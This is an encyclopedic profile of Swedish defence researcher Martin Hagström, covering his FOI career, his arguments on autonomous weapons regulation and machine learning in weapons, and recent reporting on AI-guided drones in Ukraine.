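# Martin Hagström: career and views on autonomous weapons at the Swedish Defence Research Agency

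## Who Martin Hagström is and what he does at the Swedish Defence Research Agency

Martin Hagström is a Swedish defence researcher and, according to his most recent biography, a deputy research director at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, a government agency known by its Swedish initials, FOI. He works on unmanned vehicles and autonomous systems, meaning machines that navigate and act with little or no human control. Since at least 2016 he has also written and spoken about the consequences of arming such machines. The public record consists of only a few short texts, some contributor notes and meeting programmes, and one set of slides.

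The terms "autonomous weapon system" and "international humanitarian law" recur throughout that record. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. This is the working definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation in Geneva. It appears in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the ICRC's report of an expert meeting where Hagström gave a presentation. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, keep civilian harm proportionate to the military gain, and take precautions.

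Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They later assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts. According to Digital Watch's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, one of the group's priorities for 2018 was still to reach a common understanding of which systems it was discussing.

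Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also provides an older legal check. It obliges states to examine whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, a process lawyers call an Article 36 review. People disagree about how far such reviews can go with autonomous weapons. The British campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, argued in *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* that they are useful but not a full answer. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies armaments and disarmament, hosted a conference on how to review cyber technologies, artificial intelligence and robotics, and human enhancement.

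### FOI and its main customer

FOI carries out research, method and technology development, and inquiries for Sweden's "total defence", which covers both military and civil defence, according to Government Offices of Sweden's *Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI)*. Its legal task also includes supporting disarmament, non-proliferation and international security, and doing defence intelligence work, according to a government inquiry, SOU's *Forskning och utveckling på försvarsområdet* (2016) (research and development in defence). Hagström has done some work both helping the Swedish military with new technology and supporting arms control, a combination that looks less odd given that FOI has a duty to do both.

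The inquiry's figures are for 2015, around when Hagström first appears in the public record. FOI then had about 960 employees, 750 of them researchers and analysts, at four sites: Kista, Grindsjön, Linköping and Umeå. Its income was 1,141 million kronor. About a sixth came as direct government grants, and FOI had to earn the rest from customers. The Armed Forces and the defence procurement agency, FMV, together accounted for 59 per cent of turnover, and the Government Offices for 18 per cent. Another 11 per cent was research money that FOI won in open calls, mostly from the EU.

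The Supreme Commander sets a strategic direction for the research the Armed Forces commission, and planners turn it first into an orientation plan and then into a detailed plan for research and technology development (FoT in Swedish). "FoT groups", one for each research area, do most of the practical work. Each is chaired by someone at Armed Forces Headquarters who also has another job, and includes the relevant headquarters departments and the agencies that do the research. The group defines and ranks what the Armed Forces need to know, drafts the plans, and is then supposed to make sure the results reach military units and equipment purchasing.

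Most of this research serves needs five to ten years ahead. The Armed Forces' collective order to FOI was worth 270 million kronor in 2015, down from 396 million in 2008, not adjusted for inflation.

The Armed Forces, as the customer, formally decide what research to commission, but they seem to have relied heavily on the people they were commissioning. The SOU inquiry noted in 2016 that the Armed Forces had had no chief scientist since 2013. Ten years later, in *Försvarsforskning* (defence research), Henrik Friman still listed a limited capacity to commission research among the system's main problems. Friman pointed out that officers in key posts move on after two or three years, while FOI can plan its staffing over a longer period. A research manager who stays at FOI and helps the Armed Forces plan is therefore likely to have a good deal of informal influence. Outsiders cannot tell how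 much Hagström has had, because no public document ties a particular research decision to him.

### Posts and training

The earliest dated record of Hagström's position is from June 2016. *Mördarrobotar eller vapen som kan fatta etiska beslut* (killer robots or weapons that can make ethical decisions) lists him in its byline as research leader for autonomous systems in FOI's division for defence and security systems (Hagström, 2016). Two months earlier, he had been in Geneva for the CCW talks. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2016), listed him, spelled "Hagstrøm", as an expert for a session on 13 April. The agenda covered accountability for violations of humanitarian law, resilience against programming errors and cyberattacks, and testing, including what the military might learn from how autonomous civilian systems are tested.

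By April 2018 Hagström was deputy research director and was managing a programme for the Swedish Armed Forces, according to *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies*, Digital Watch's report on an event in Geneva. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Amadae and Avin, 2019), a SIPRI volume to which he contributed, lists the same title in its contributor notes.

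The fullest account of Hagström's work is a 2025 speaker biography from Navy Leaders, a conference organiser. It describes him as deputy research director and programme manager for "Unmanned vehicles and Autonomous systems", responsible for giving support and direction to the Armed Forces' research planning. According to the biography, his background is in autonomous systems, navigation and control, and his research includes the regulation and legal aspects of unmanned vehicles and autonomous weapon systems. Navigation means working out where a vehicle is and how it is moving. Control means using feedback to correct the difference between what the machine is doing and what it should be doing, many times a second.

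The name of that programme suggests how the field has grown. The SOU inquiry listed the ten research areas that the Armed Forces would fund from 2017, including underwater technology, electronic warfare and air systems. Neither unmanned vehicles nor autonomy was a separate area on that list or among FOI's eleven internal research areas. The Armed Forces did name unmanned vehicles and artificial intelligence as fields that needed new or larger efforts, but warned that they would have to drop existing priorities to pay for them. The subject evidently got a programme sometime before 2025, and Hagström was running it.

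Both ICRC and Digital Watch call Hagström "Dr", so he presumably has a doctorate, but the subject, university and year are unknown. Web searches found no doctoral thesis, no FOI report under his name and no change of post in 2026. This is weak evidence, because the searches did not cover FOI's own report database and some Swedish defence research is secret. If a thesis by a Martin Hagström did turn up, it could be a namesake's unless it had a visible link to FOI.

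### The NavyTech talk of February 2025

*On the challenges of research* (Hagström, 2025), a talk given at the naval technology conference NavyTech on 11 February 2025, sets out how Hagström thinks defence research should work. The talk survives only as slides, whose headings and half-sentences include little of his reasoning. They are still the best public evidence of how he directs research, because everything else he has published is about weapons and law.

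He opened with three difficulties: identifying the future military problem, explaining to military users why they need knowledge for the future, and getting scientists to work on the right problem. These difficulties come from working between researchers and the military, not from the technology, and they closely match the job of an FoT group.

Hagström's central claim about the technology is that automation is generic from the engineer's point of view but very specific to its context once somebody wants to use it. For example, the feedback loop that holds an aircraft at a set altitude has much the same mathematics as the one that holds a submarine drone at a set depth, but an engineer has to build a separate model of each environment.

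Hagström used navigation without satellites as one of his examples. Jamming can deprive a vehicle of satellite positioning, and the signals do not reach vehicles under water. He said that applications have different requirements and that no generic solution exists, although customers would naturally like a single replacement.

One slide compares trains, cars and aircraft. To a control engineer, a train is trivial because it moves in one dimension, a car is slightly harder because it moves in two, and an aircraft is the most complex because it moves in three. But according to Hagström, experience has shown that safe automation is very difficult for rail and least difficult for aircraft.

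He gave no explanation on the slide. A plausible one is that the number of dimensions measures how hard it is to control where a vehicle goes, while safety depends more on what may be in its way and how it can respond. A train cannot swerve and needs a long distance to stop, and an ordinary railway line has level crossings, animals and people on it. Airspace is mostly empty, and controllers keep aircraft apart.

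The comparison has limits. Driverless metros have run for decades, while airliners still carry pilots for situations the automation can't handle. But the metros if anything support the general point, since their builders made them driverless by closing off the track, which changed the environment rather than the control problem.

For a naval audience, the obvious application was the autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), a robot submarine that works without a cable or a pilot. Hagström listed its uses as mapping, surveillance and searching for mines. He argued that research was still needed, and answered the objection that the technology already exists by saying, roughly, that it exists for other places. The coasts of Sweden and Finland are, in his word, "fractal", broken into islands, inlets and rocks at every scale, so a vehicle that does well off a deep-water coast may not cope there.

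Fishing nets are another hazard, hard to detect and fatal to the smaller vehicles. They are a very good example of what he means by context, because somebody has to know that local fishermen put them there, and no amount of general progress in control theory would provide that knowledge.

The research topics he listed for these vehicles show how their requirements conflict. Path planning, for instance, has to keep the vehicle's signatures low, meaning the noise and other traces an enemy could use to find it, while collecting as much information as possible. Covering the seabed thoroughly generally takes longer, which gives an enemy more chances to find the vehicle. Several vehicles could share the work, but then they must cooperate where communication is poor or absent. Each vehicle also has to detect faults and recover from them by itself.

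Hagström sorted the autonomy research into layers:

- Enabling technologies, such as navigation and communication.
- Systems autonomy, which covers control of the vehicle and its safety-critical functions, those whose failure can injure or kill.
- Mission autonomy, which means breaking a military mission down into subtasks that a machine can perform.

In a search for mines, determining the vehicle's position belongs to the first layer, and holding depth or surviving a failed motor belongs to the second. The third would include dividing up the search area and deciding which suspicious objects to re-examine. Hagström connected this last layer with mission-type tactics, in which a military commander states the goal and leaves the method to subordinates. That standard is demanding for a machine because a list of automated subtasks covers only the cases somebody thought of, while a subordinate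 officer can usually guess what the commander would have wanted when the plan fails.

Around these layers he placed the work with operators, legal and ethical questions, and the assessment of combat effect. The slides don't mention weapons that choose their own targets. He warns in them that international law is only the start of the legal problem. States interpret it differently, and the technical safety standards below it have developed separately in each industry, so that even aircraft software and air traffic control software have different histories.

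He also asked users to identify the added value of an unmanned system and to look for its weaknesses and ways around it. In *Autonoma örlogsfartyg* (autonomous warships), Mattias Eile examined that added value for whole ships in 2025. Eile compared a simplified ship with and without a crew, assuming that the navy puts the money saved on crew into the equipment that makes the ship autonomous. The comparison did not favour autonomous warships for now, though Eile did not rule out more automation at sea.

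On a slide headed "Fight tonight!", a military slogan for being ready with what one has, Hagström asked why innovation alone would not be enough. He answered that innovation uses up knowledge that somebody must first have produced. Pressure to innovate quickly has grown since. In January 2026 the defence minister announced 4 billion kronor for unmanned systems to be delivered within two years, including drones for marine surveillance and minesweeping, according to Marine Link's *Sweden to Spend $440m on Unmanned Military Drone Systems* (2026). The government also told the Armed Forces to set up a defence innovation function for rapid adaptation, and told FOI to lend it expertise (Regeringen, 2026). Any time FOI's researchers spend there takes them away from the longer-term work that Hagström was defending.

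He ended by saying that research requires experiments, "not only demonstrations", and that researchers should share the data. A demonstration shows that a system can work, usually in conditions that suit it, so experiments are needed to learn how it fails in the archipelago.

Friman regards the loss of Sweden's demonstrator programmes in the 2000s as the point where research became disconnected from military use. Those programmes tested and adapted new technology against actual military needs, which is close to what Hagström calls an experiment, so the two views conflict less than they first appear to. Despite its name, Demo Ucav, a current Swedish project with FOI among its partners, has the same ambition. UAS Vision's *Project Demo UCAV Boosts Sweden’s Unmanned Systems Development* describes it as an effort to build knowledge about unmanned aircraft and test technology early, without producing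 an operational system.

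## His 2016 argument that no technical line separates automatic from autonomous weapons

Hagström argued twice in the spring of 2016 that engineers cannot say where an automatic weapon ends and an autonomous one begins. On 15 March he spoke in the opening session of a two-day ICRC meeting at Versoix, near Geneva, for representatives of 20 states and 14 experts. On 13 June the Swedish site *Mänsklig säkerhet* (human security) published his essay on killer robots, which deals more with politics and with who is responsible when a weapon does something nobody wanted.

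The ICRC's report of the meeting includes a summary that Hagström provided under his own responsibility. Its separate account of the discussion names nobody because the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which allows participants to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it. Hagström attended as one of Sweden's three government experts, but the report does not present his summary as Swedish policy.

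### Old weapons and new labels

Hagström began by pointing out that weapons without an operator are old. If "autonomous" only means working without a person after launch, autonomous weapons date from the First World War, when engineers developed aerial torpedoes, ground-to-ground missiles that flew entirely by themselves. Guided missiles developed further in the Second World War, and most states now own weapons that guide themselves to some degree.

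His historical point holds, but the aerial torpedo is a weaker example of it than it seems. The crew had already chosen where to send the torpedo, which steered itself but did not select a target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) leaves out weapons whose autonomy lies only in navigation, or in locking on to a target that somebody has already picked. Mines are a better precedent, and the same paper counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. There were also many newer examples by 2016. According to the ICRC's background paper for Versoix, at least 30 states had systems that shoot down incoming missiles or shells by themselves, some in use since the 1980s. The background paper also listed STRIX, a Swedish mortar round that finds its target with its own sensors.

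In Hagström's view, mainly the label changes over time. People tend to call a single function "automatic" and several automatic functions put together "autonomous". They also call familiar technology "automatic" and technology that is new to them "autonomous". An autopilot now counts as simple automation, although it flies the aircraft. All three speakers in his session agreed that no clear line separates automatic from autonomous weapons.

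### Gusts, roads and the design space

Engineers call a system "autonomous" if it can act in an unknown environment, or handle unexpected events, without direct influence from an operator. "Unexpected" here only means that nobody has foreseen the event in detail, since programmers can hardly write instructions for something they never thought of. For example, the designers of a self-driving car know that roads turn and have described turning roads in a model of the environment, even though they don't know exactly how the next road turns.

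Hagström's main example was the autopilot. Its designers start from a mathematical model of how the aircraft reacts: it climbs when the elevator, a control surface on the tail, goes up, and it turns when the rudder moves sideways. The model also covers gravity, wind and the Earth's rotation. If a gust pushes the aircraft below its set height, the autopilot measures the error, uses the model to calculate how much elevator would remove it, moves the elevator and measures again. The designers couldn't know when a gust would come or how strong it would be, but they knew that gusts happen and loads shift, and they designed the controller to handle a range of both.

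He called the world that the model describes the system's "design space". The system can handle variation within that space, but its response outside it is "unpredictable by definition", so nobody can foresee whether it will turn out well or badly. For example, heavy ice on the wings could put an autopilot outside its design space if its designers had left ice out of the model.

The model does not have to consist of equations. Machine learning, the subject of his 2019 chapter, can produce a "black box", a model that works even though no human understands all its details. A black box also has a design space, but its limits are presumably harder to find because nobody wrote them down.

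This is a better argument against a technical line than the example of the century-old missiles. Every system, from a plain autopilot to an elaborate weapon, calculates its response from a model, and the models differ in how much of the world they cover. Engineers enlarge the design space gradually, and no step in that process makes a machine stop following its model and start governing itself.

A weapon could also surprise its user in conditions that its designers had allowed for, not only at the edge of its design space. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, told the Versoix meeting that a machine never does anything outside its programming, even with machine learning. He attributed unpredictability to uncertain environments, complex algorithms and unexpected failures. Engineers can estimate these risks statistically, as they do for self-driving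 cars, and might be able to bound the worst case, though with great difficulty.

War also makes it harder to stay inside the design space because an enemy, unlike the gusts that affect an autopilot, will look for conditions that the model leaves out. At Versoix, one speaker cited the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where US Marines had a split second to tell fighters from civilians, and said it might never be possible to predict how a machine would handle that.

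### "Computers compute"

Hagström blamed much of the confusion on vocabulary. "Autonomous" suggests self-government, so people ask whether these weapons will make decisions over life and death. He replied that a machine's "decision" is the result of a calculation, and that machine "learning" means finding patterns and storing them in a model. He admitted in the Swedish essay that such words are common and often practical, and at Versoix he himself wrote that an autopilot must "understand" the aircraft (the quotation marks are his). But he thought the debate would be clearer if people replaced such words with technical descriptions.

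Some official definitions of the time deserved the criticism. A British doctrine note from 2011 reserved "autonomous" for a system that can understand higher-level intent. John Stroud-Turp of the UK Ministry of Defence told the Versoix meeting that technology was extremely unlikely to produce such a system and that the UK had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. Under that definition, the promise ruled out very little. The Russian defence ministry's encyclopedia defined a "combat robot" partly by its humanlike behaviour, which an engineer cannot measure.

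Like Hagström, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 warned at Versoix against treating machines as agents, and said that machines do not apply the law. But Moyes wanted much stricter rules. He concluded that humans must make a legal judgement about each attack, and that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without one. Hagström did not propose such a requirement.

He linked the vocabulary to science fiction, which he recommended as a guide to the debate because every threat and opportunity people raise has already appeared there. He mentioned the Terminator films, with their artificial intelligence Skynet, and Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), in which self-learning weapons come to threaten all of humanity. He also cited *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which he read as a story about automation and accidental nuclear war.

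This may explain where the fears get their imagery, but a fear that resembles a film plot can still be justified. Three years later, Hagström contributed to a SIPRI volume on artificial intelligence and nuclear risk. Other objections don't assume that machines will rebel. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) also begins with *The Terminator* and other screen fiction, then argues that autonomous weapons could be incompatible with the humanitarian spirit of the law even if they followed its rules strictly.

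In the essay, Hagström also wrote that few people in the debate know anything outside their own field. He said technical experts without military experience describe threats that officers find unrealistic, while officers see possibilities that people with a deeper grasp of the technology find unrealistic. He added that several participants benefit from the confusion, but did not name them.

### Rules for developers and commanders

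Hagström suggested that, without a technical line to rely on, regulators could base requirements for autonomous weapons on reliability, development procedures, doctrine and training. He drew on aerospace, nuclear power and railways, which he grouped with weapons as safety-critical systems. Accidents with these systems seldom have a single cause. Many people develop such a system over a long time, others manufacture it, and often a different organisation operates it. Because it is so hard to trace a failure to one person afterwards, many industries have laws and standards for the work beforehand.

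Machines are useful in combat partly because they react within fractions of a second, and requiring a person to approve each shot removes that advantage. Hagström acknowledged that human control of a weapon's effect conflicts with the weapon's performance. He said armed forces already deal with this conflict by settling much of the decision in advance through doctrine, manuals and rules of engagement, and that more complex weapons need more of this preparation.

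It is unclear how much such rules would achieve. Another Versoix speaker said that civilian industry had no standards for testing autonomous systems and no agreement on how much failure to tolerate. By 2019 there were civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars, but these required human supervision and a way to intervene or switch the machine off (ICRC 2019). Hagström's proposal covers these requirements only with the word "controllability".

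Preparation doesn't remove the danger either. One speaker said that the Patriot missile-defence system had apparently caused two friendly-fire incidents in 13 engagements during one period of operations. The sample is tiny, but Patriot has trained crews and an established doctrine, so the incidents are some evidence against relying on those alone.

In the Swedish essay, Hagström writes that hundreds or thousands of people write the code for a fully automated weapon, so nobody can single out one programmer afterwards as its designer. People must therefore agree in advance how the system should work and in which situations. Whoever uses it in war must assess the risks and consequences, and the commander is legally responsible for its effects.

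This describes the commander's duty well enough, but a court might still be unable to convict anyone. Paola Gaeta, a law professor in Geneva, explained at Versoix that the International Criminal Court requires proof that the commander intended the violation or knew for certain that it would happen. Most commanders would only have accepted a risk that the weapon might select the wrong target. Under Additional Protocol I and customary law, accepting that risk can be enough, so national courts could convict where the international court could not. A state can also be responsible, and owe compensation, without proof of intent.

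Hagström wrote that a complex system can be hard to understand and therefore hard to use, but he also expected the commander to understand it well enough to answer for what it does. He didn't say what should happen if no commander understands the system that well. The obvious answer is that nobody should use it, which would be a limit on weapons, although not a technical one.

### Where others would put the limit

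Hagström's argument counts most against proposals for a technical threshold. At Versoix, Colonel Zhang Xinli of China's defence ministry suggested reserving the term "autonomous weapons" for future weapons with sufficiently high artificial intelligence. Another participant thought it possible to define the systems of concern and draw a red line for those that states must prohibit. Hagström asked how anyone would set a limit for the technology, why the technology should reach that limit today, and whether it had already passed it.

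But lawmakers often set limits that don't match any natural boundary. Countries set a blood alcohol limit for drivers, for example, even though nothing special happens to a driver at that exact level. States could also limit how long a weapon may stay active or how large an area it may cover, both of which are easy to measure. Hagström claimed only that a line between automatic and autonomous weapons was difficult to imagine "from a technical perspective", not that no line was possible.

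*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) singles out weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. "AI" is as vague a label as "autonomous", but a model that engineers wrote differs from a black box that a computer derived from data, and the difference affects whether anyone can foresee what the weapon will do. Hagström drew that distinction in 2016, so he may have supplied a technical line himself, although he did not propose to regulate by it.

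His argument doesn't affect the ICRC's working definition, which depends on the human's role and applies whether a weapon's makers call it highly automated or fully autonomous. It supports the ICRC's choice to ignore that distinction. But that choice makes the definition broad, and some participants at Versoix thought it too broad for regulation because it includes weapons that states consider legal. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes a similar complaint about the definitions that critics of these weapons use.

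iPRAW, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, gave the CCW experts a good example in 2019 of why the human role matters more than the label. Imagine a system that intercepts incoming munitions, and another that also fires back at their source. Both select and attack without human intervention. Good design and supervision might be enough for the first, while the second needs a person who understands the situation at the source and makes a legal judgement before it fires.

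iPRAW differed from Hagström on predictability, though. The panel regarded it as a technical feature of the system, so in its view confining a weapon to a small area and a short time may reduce the harm but does not make the system more predictable. Hagström's account implies that predictability depends on the fit between model and surroundings, in which case confinement makes a weapon more predictable whenever it keeps the weapon inside its design space. That view seems more useful to a commander, who has to foresee what will happen in one place on one day.

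Alan Schuller of the US Naval War College, who spoke in the same session at Versoix, also called the search for a line futile, but proposed a legal threshold instead. He divided targeting into the steps of the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) and asked which of these people had handed over to a computer. In his view, if a machine finds and hits a narrowly defined target that a human gave it, the human selected the target. He called a weapon potentially "unlawfully autonomous" if people hand over a combination of functions that leaves them unable to reasonably predict whether it will comply with humanitarian law.

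The two accounts are compatible, since Hagström explains why predictions fail and Schuller explains what should follow when they do. But Schuller's test is stricter, because it could rule out a weapon even if everyone had developed it carefully. Its weak point is the word "reasonably", because Schuller gave no measure of how good a prediction must be. Schuller did argue that a lower standard would let people blame computers for violations and that a higher one would be unrealistic on a battlefield.

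On 12 May 2021 the ICRC asked states, on similar grounds, to ban autonomous weapons "designed or used" in such a way that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It also asked them to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and to limit the rest, including by type of target, duration and area. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security expected many states to be guided by the ICRC's position, according to Defense One (2021).

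Hagström's argument shows why the ban on unpredictable weapons needs careful wording. Every system, even an autopilot, is unpredictable in some settings, so the word "unpredictable" cannot by itself define a class of machines. The words "or used" largely solve this, because they allow a lawyer to judge the weapon in its setting. A homing torpedo might be lawful in empty waters but not in a busy strait.

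His argument does not undermine the ban on targeting people. The ICRC based that ban partly on ethics, and it would apply even if the weapon did exactly what its designers expected. Changing the vocabulary does not weaken the ban either, because the ICRC already describes the problem in terms similar to his, as "sensor, software and machine processes" replacing human decisions. Hagström's best reply is that the commander decides on life and death by deciding to use the weapon. But the commander of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, exactly whom or what it will strike, or when and where.

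The ICRC has kept both bans in its 2026 paper and added detail about what commanders must do. They must make sure beforehand that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Hagström asked much the same of users in 2016, but the ICRC concludes that such an assessment is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and where it operates.

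## His 2019 chapter on machine learning in weapons

In 2019 Hagström wrote a seven-page chapter on what the statistical methods of machine learning could do for armed forces, and why weapon developers had been slow to adopt them. In 2016 he had mentioned machine learning only briefly, as a way to build a system's model from data instead of equations.

The chapter is part of a two-year SIPRI project on machine learning, autonomy and strategic stability, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Boulanin and colleagues use "strategic stability" to mean that states are confident no adversary could undermine their nuclear deterrent. SIPRI held workshops in Stockholm, Beijing and Colombo. Most essays in the first volume, published in May 2019, developed from talks at the Stockholm workshop of 22–23 May 2018, so Hagström presumably spoke there.

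Vincent Boulanin, the editor, placed the chapter in an opening part that clears up misconceptions about AI before other contributors discuss nuclear forces. Hagström provides technical background and makes no claim about nuclear stability. Boulanin introduced him as a military engineer and Dimitri Scheftelowitsch of TU Dortmund University as a civilian one. According to the contributor note, Hagström was then managing a programme for weapons and protection.

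### Four parts and a ship's gun

Hagström breaks an autonomous system into four parts. Sensors measure the surroundings, which for an aircraft include air pressure, acceleration and magnetic fields. A mathematical model turns the measurements into the system's "state", which includes its speed, height and direction. A "decision" calculator (the quotation marks are his) works out what to do, and actuators, such as the motors that move a rudder, carry it out. The scheme applies both to a missile and to a program that only advises an officer.

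Hagström points out that existing automated weapons mostly have a narrow design space, meaning their models cover few conditions. His main example is Phalanx, a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. It has its own tracking radar and a computer that calculates the target's position, aims the gun and fires. Missiles arrive too fast for a person to do this, so the crew has to use the automatic mode.

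Before switching on the gun, its operators must follow elaborate procedures to make sure that nothing nearby could be mistaken for an enemy target. In Hagström's account, these procedures are how people control the gun. The operators analyse the situation beforehand, use the gun only where it is suitable and follow strict protocols, which is also how they comply with humanitarian law.

The Phalanx is a convincing example of control without anyone approving each shot, but it depends on favourable circumstances. The crew is next to the gun and can check the surroundings, and few civilian objects fly at a ship like a missile. A drone that searches a town for targets long after launch has neither advantage, and Hagström didn't claim that the Phalanx procedures would work for such weapons. He also warned that control of a complex system can fail even when people exercise it, and on fatal accidents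 he cited a study of the Patriot system.

### When data work better than equations

According to Hagström, machine learning suits problems with plenty of data and no concise mathematical description. Where engineers do have good equations, as for the forces on an aircraft, it has proved less useful. The lift on a wing, for example, is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the wing area and C a coefficient for the wing's shape and angle. An engineer can read off that doubling the speed quadruples the lift, without testing every speed.

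No such formula can identify a tank from the brightness of a million pixels. But a computer can find a pattern in thousands of pictures of tanks, and Hagström names target recognition as a common use of machine learning in research projects. Recognising objects is still far from understanding a scene. Scheftelowitsch cites a picture from the German driving test that shows a ball on a residential road. The ball is a minor detail, but a driver knows that a child may run after it.

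Hagström also listed uses outside the weapon itself:

- Anomaly detection: the computer learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs.
- Surveillance: software helps analysts with the images that a drone may send back for many hours.
- Decision support: a program analyses data and proposes courses of action, as programs in medicine and marketing already did.

### Why weapon developers held back

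In 2019 Hagström wrote that machine learning methods were "not yet commonly used in weapon systems", although many research programmes were trying them. He saw several obstacles, one of which was predictability. A commander must be able to predict what a weapon will do to use it lawfully, but an enemy who can also predict this may be able to deceive the weapon.

Engineers can sometimes make a weapon predictable to its user but not to the enemy. A missile can weave at random to make it harder to shoot down, while its commander still knows where it will hit. This is much harder with target recognition. If a weapon attacks anything shaped like a tank, an enemy who learns this can build plywood decoys. With a learned model, the developers may not know the rule themselves, and Hagström noted that the difficulty of proving such a system predictable also makes it hard to rule out weaknesses an enemy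 could exploit.

Another obstacle is verification, which means checking that a system does what its designers intended. Engineers can inspect equations term by term and work out where they stop being valid, but with a black box they mostly have to feed it examples and count the errors. A thousand independent tests without an error would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 0.3 per cent in conditions like those of the tests.

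Hagström called the design of transparent models an open research problem and wrote that machine learning "complicates" testing and verification. In his summary, Boulanin went further than Hagström and wrote that existing methods cannot certify such models at all.

Data is also scarce. A carmaker can collect it by having people drive around for months with the sensors running, but developers can hardly do that with a weapon that doesn't exist yet. They can simulate the data, but a simulation contains only what its programmers put in. If they left out smoke, the model learns nothing about smoke. The shortage matters less for target recognition than for other problems, because even a new weapon has to recognize things that already exist, such as trucks.

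### Machine learning in drones over Ukraine

Hagström's "not yet" is now out of date. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that Russia and Ukraine both use AI in several drone models for the "last mile" of an attack. A remote pilot picks the target, and software steers the drone into it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that reporting, describes this use of machine vision as "at scale".

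This doesn't count much against the rest of the chapter. Hagström thought machine learning was well suited to image recognition, and following a target that a person has chosen is easier than choosing one. Ukraine's own rules are somewhat unclear, though. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, which seems to conflict with Kramer's account unless the prohibition covers only the choice of target.

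Other reports describe software with a larger role. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) described Ukrainian drones that coordinated with each other in combat and chose when and how to attack. In June 2026 New Scientist reported a test in which humans made no decisions after launch. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He said that around mid-2024 ten quadcopters flew to the front near Chasiv Yar and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which their software searched for targets and attacked them.

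People later sent piloted drones to look at the result and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) (Ukraine held a test in which fully autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers). The claim comes from one man in the drone business, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Even if it is true, we learn little from it about target recognition. The drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), so their software did not have to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

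A Russian attack on 6 July 2026 is better documented. A small Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer reported that its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, where its software was to choose the exact target, probably a propane tank. Investigators found no antenna for a pilot's signals, but they found an Nvidia minicomputer, which costs a few hundred dollars. It held pictures of the terrain for navigation and code that showed what kinds of object the drone would attack.

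Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are not neutral. But reporters photographed such computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza pointed out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

This case involves all of the obstacles Hagström described. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone was trained "in virtual reality", so its makers apparently relied on simulated data. The drone hit a wall on its way to the gas station. If its programmers had left that wall out of the simulation, that would be the sort of gap Hagström had in mind, but one crash doesn't prove that the simulation was at fault.

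The computer was not encrypted either, so Ukrainian experts could read which objects the software looked for. Ukraine can now cover up such tanks or set out decoys. On verification, Hagström described developers who test a weapon extensively before anyone fields it. Ukraine says that Russia has instead been testing these drones in attacks on the city of Zaporizhzhia since May. Some of the drones failed to explode.

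The obstacles were real, but they did not keep machine learning out of weapons. Hagström attributed its slow adoption largely to developers' caution, but developers can choose to be less cautious. An aircraft manufacturer tests thoroughly because a crash would kill its customers. If a cheap drone fails, the attacker loses only the drone, and any other harm falls on the people on the ground. Some other contributors to the 2019 volume foresaw this more clearly, at least for nuclear-armed states. According to Boulanin and colleagues, they feared that such states would lower their reliability standards to keep a technological lead. Hagström only insisted that safety and predictability were important.

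According to Kramer, some experts argue that weapons should be required to have AI, because a drone that checks its target before striking is safer than a shell that hits whatever is there. That may well be true of some weapons, and one could object on these grounds that Hagström held learned models to too high a standard. But testing the claim requires knowing the drone's error rate, and measuring that rate in realistic conditions is the same verification problem.

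Verification has also become harder in ways that Hagström did not discuss. According to Small Wars Journal, a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators struggle to establish whether an attack was lawful. Developers presumably learn less from its failures too. A software update can also change what a weapon does within a week, so a test result applies only to the version tested, but armed forces built their procedures around hardware that stays much the same for years.

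Not every force has accepted these risks. Western programmes still aim to have a person make the decision to kill. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous drones. But Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said its forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets by themselves.

### Decision support in the Iran war

In the US campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, AI mattered most in planning the strikes. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Maven had already provided targeting information for US airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in 2024.

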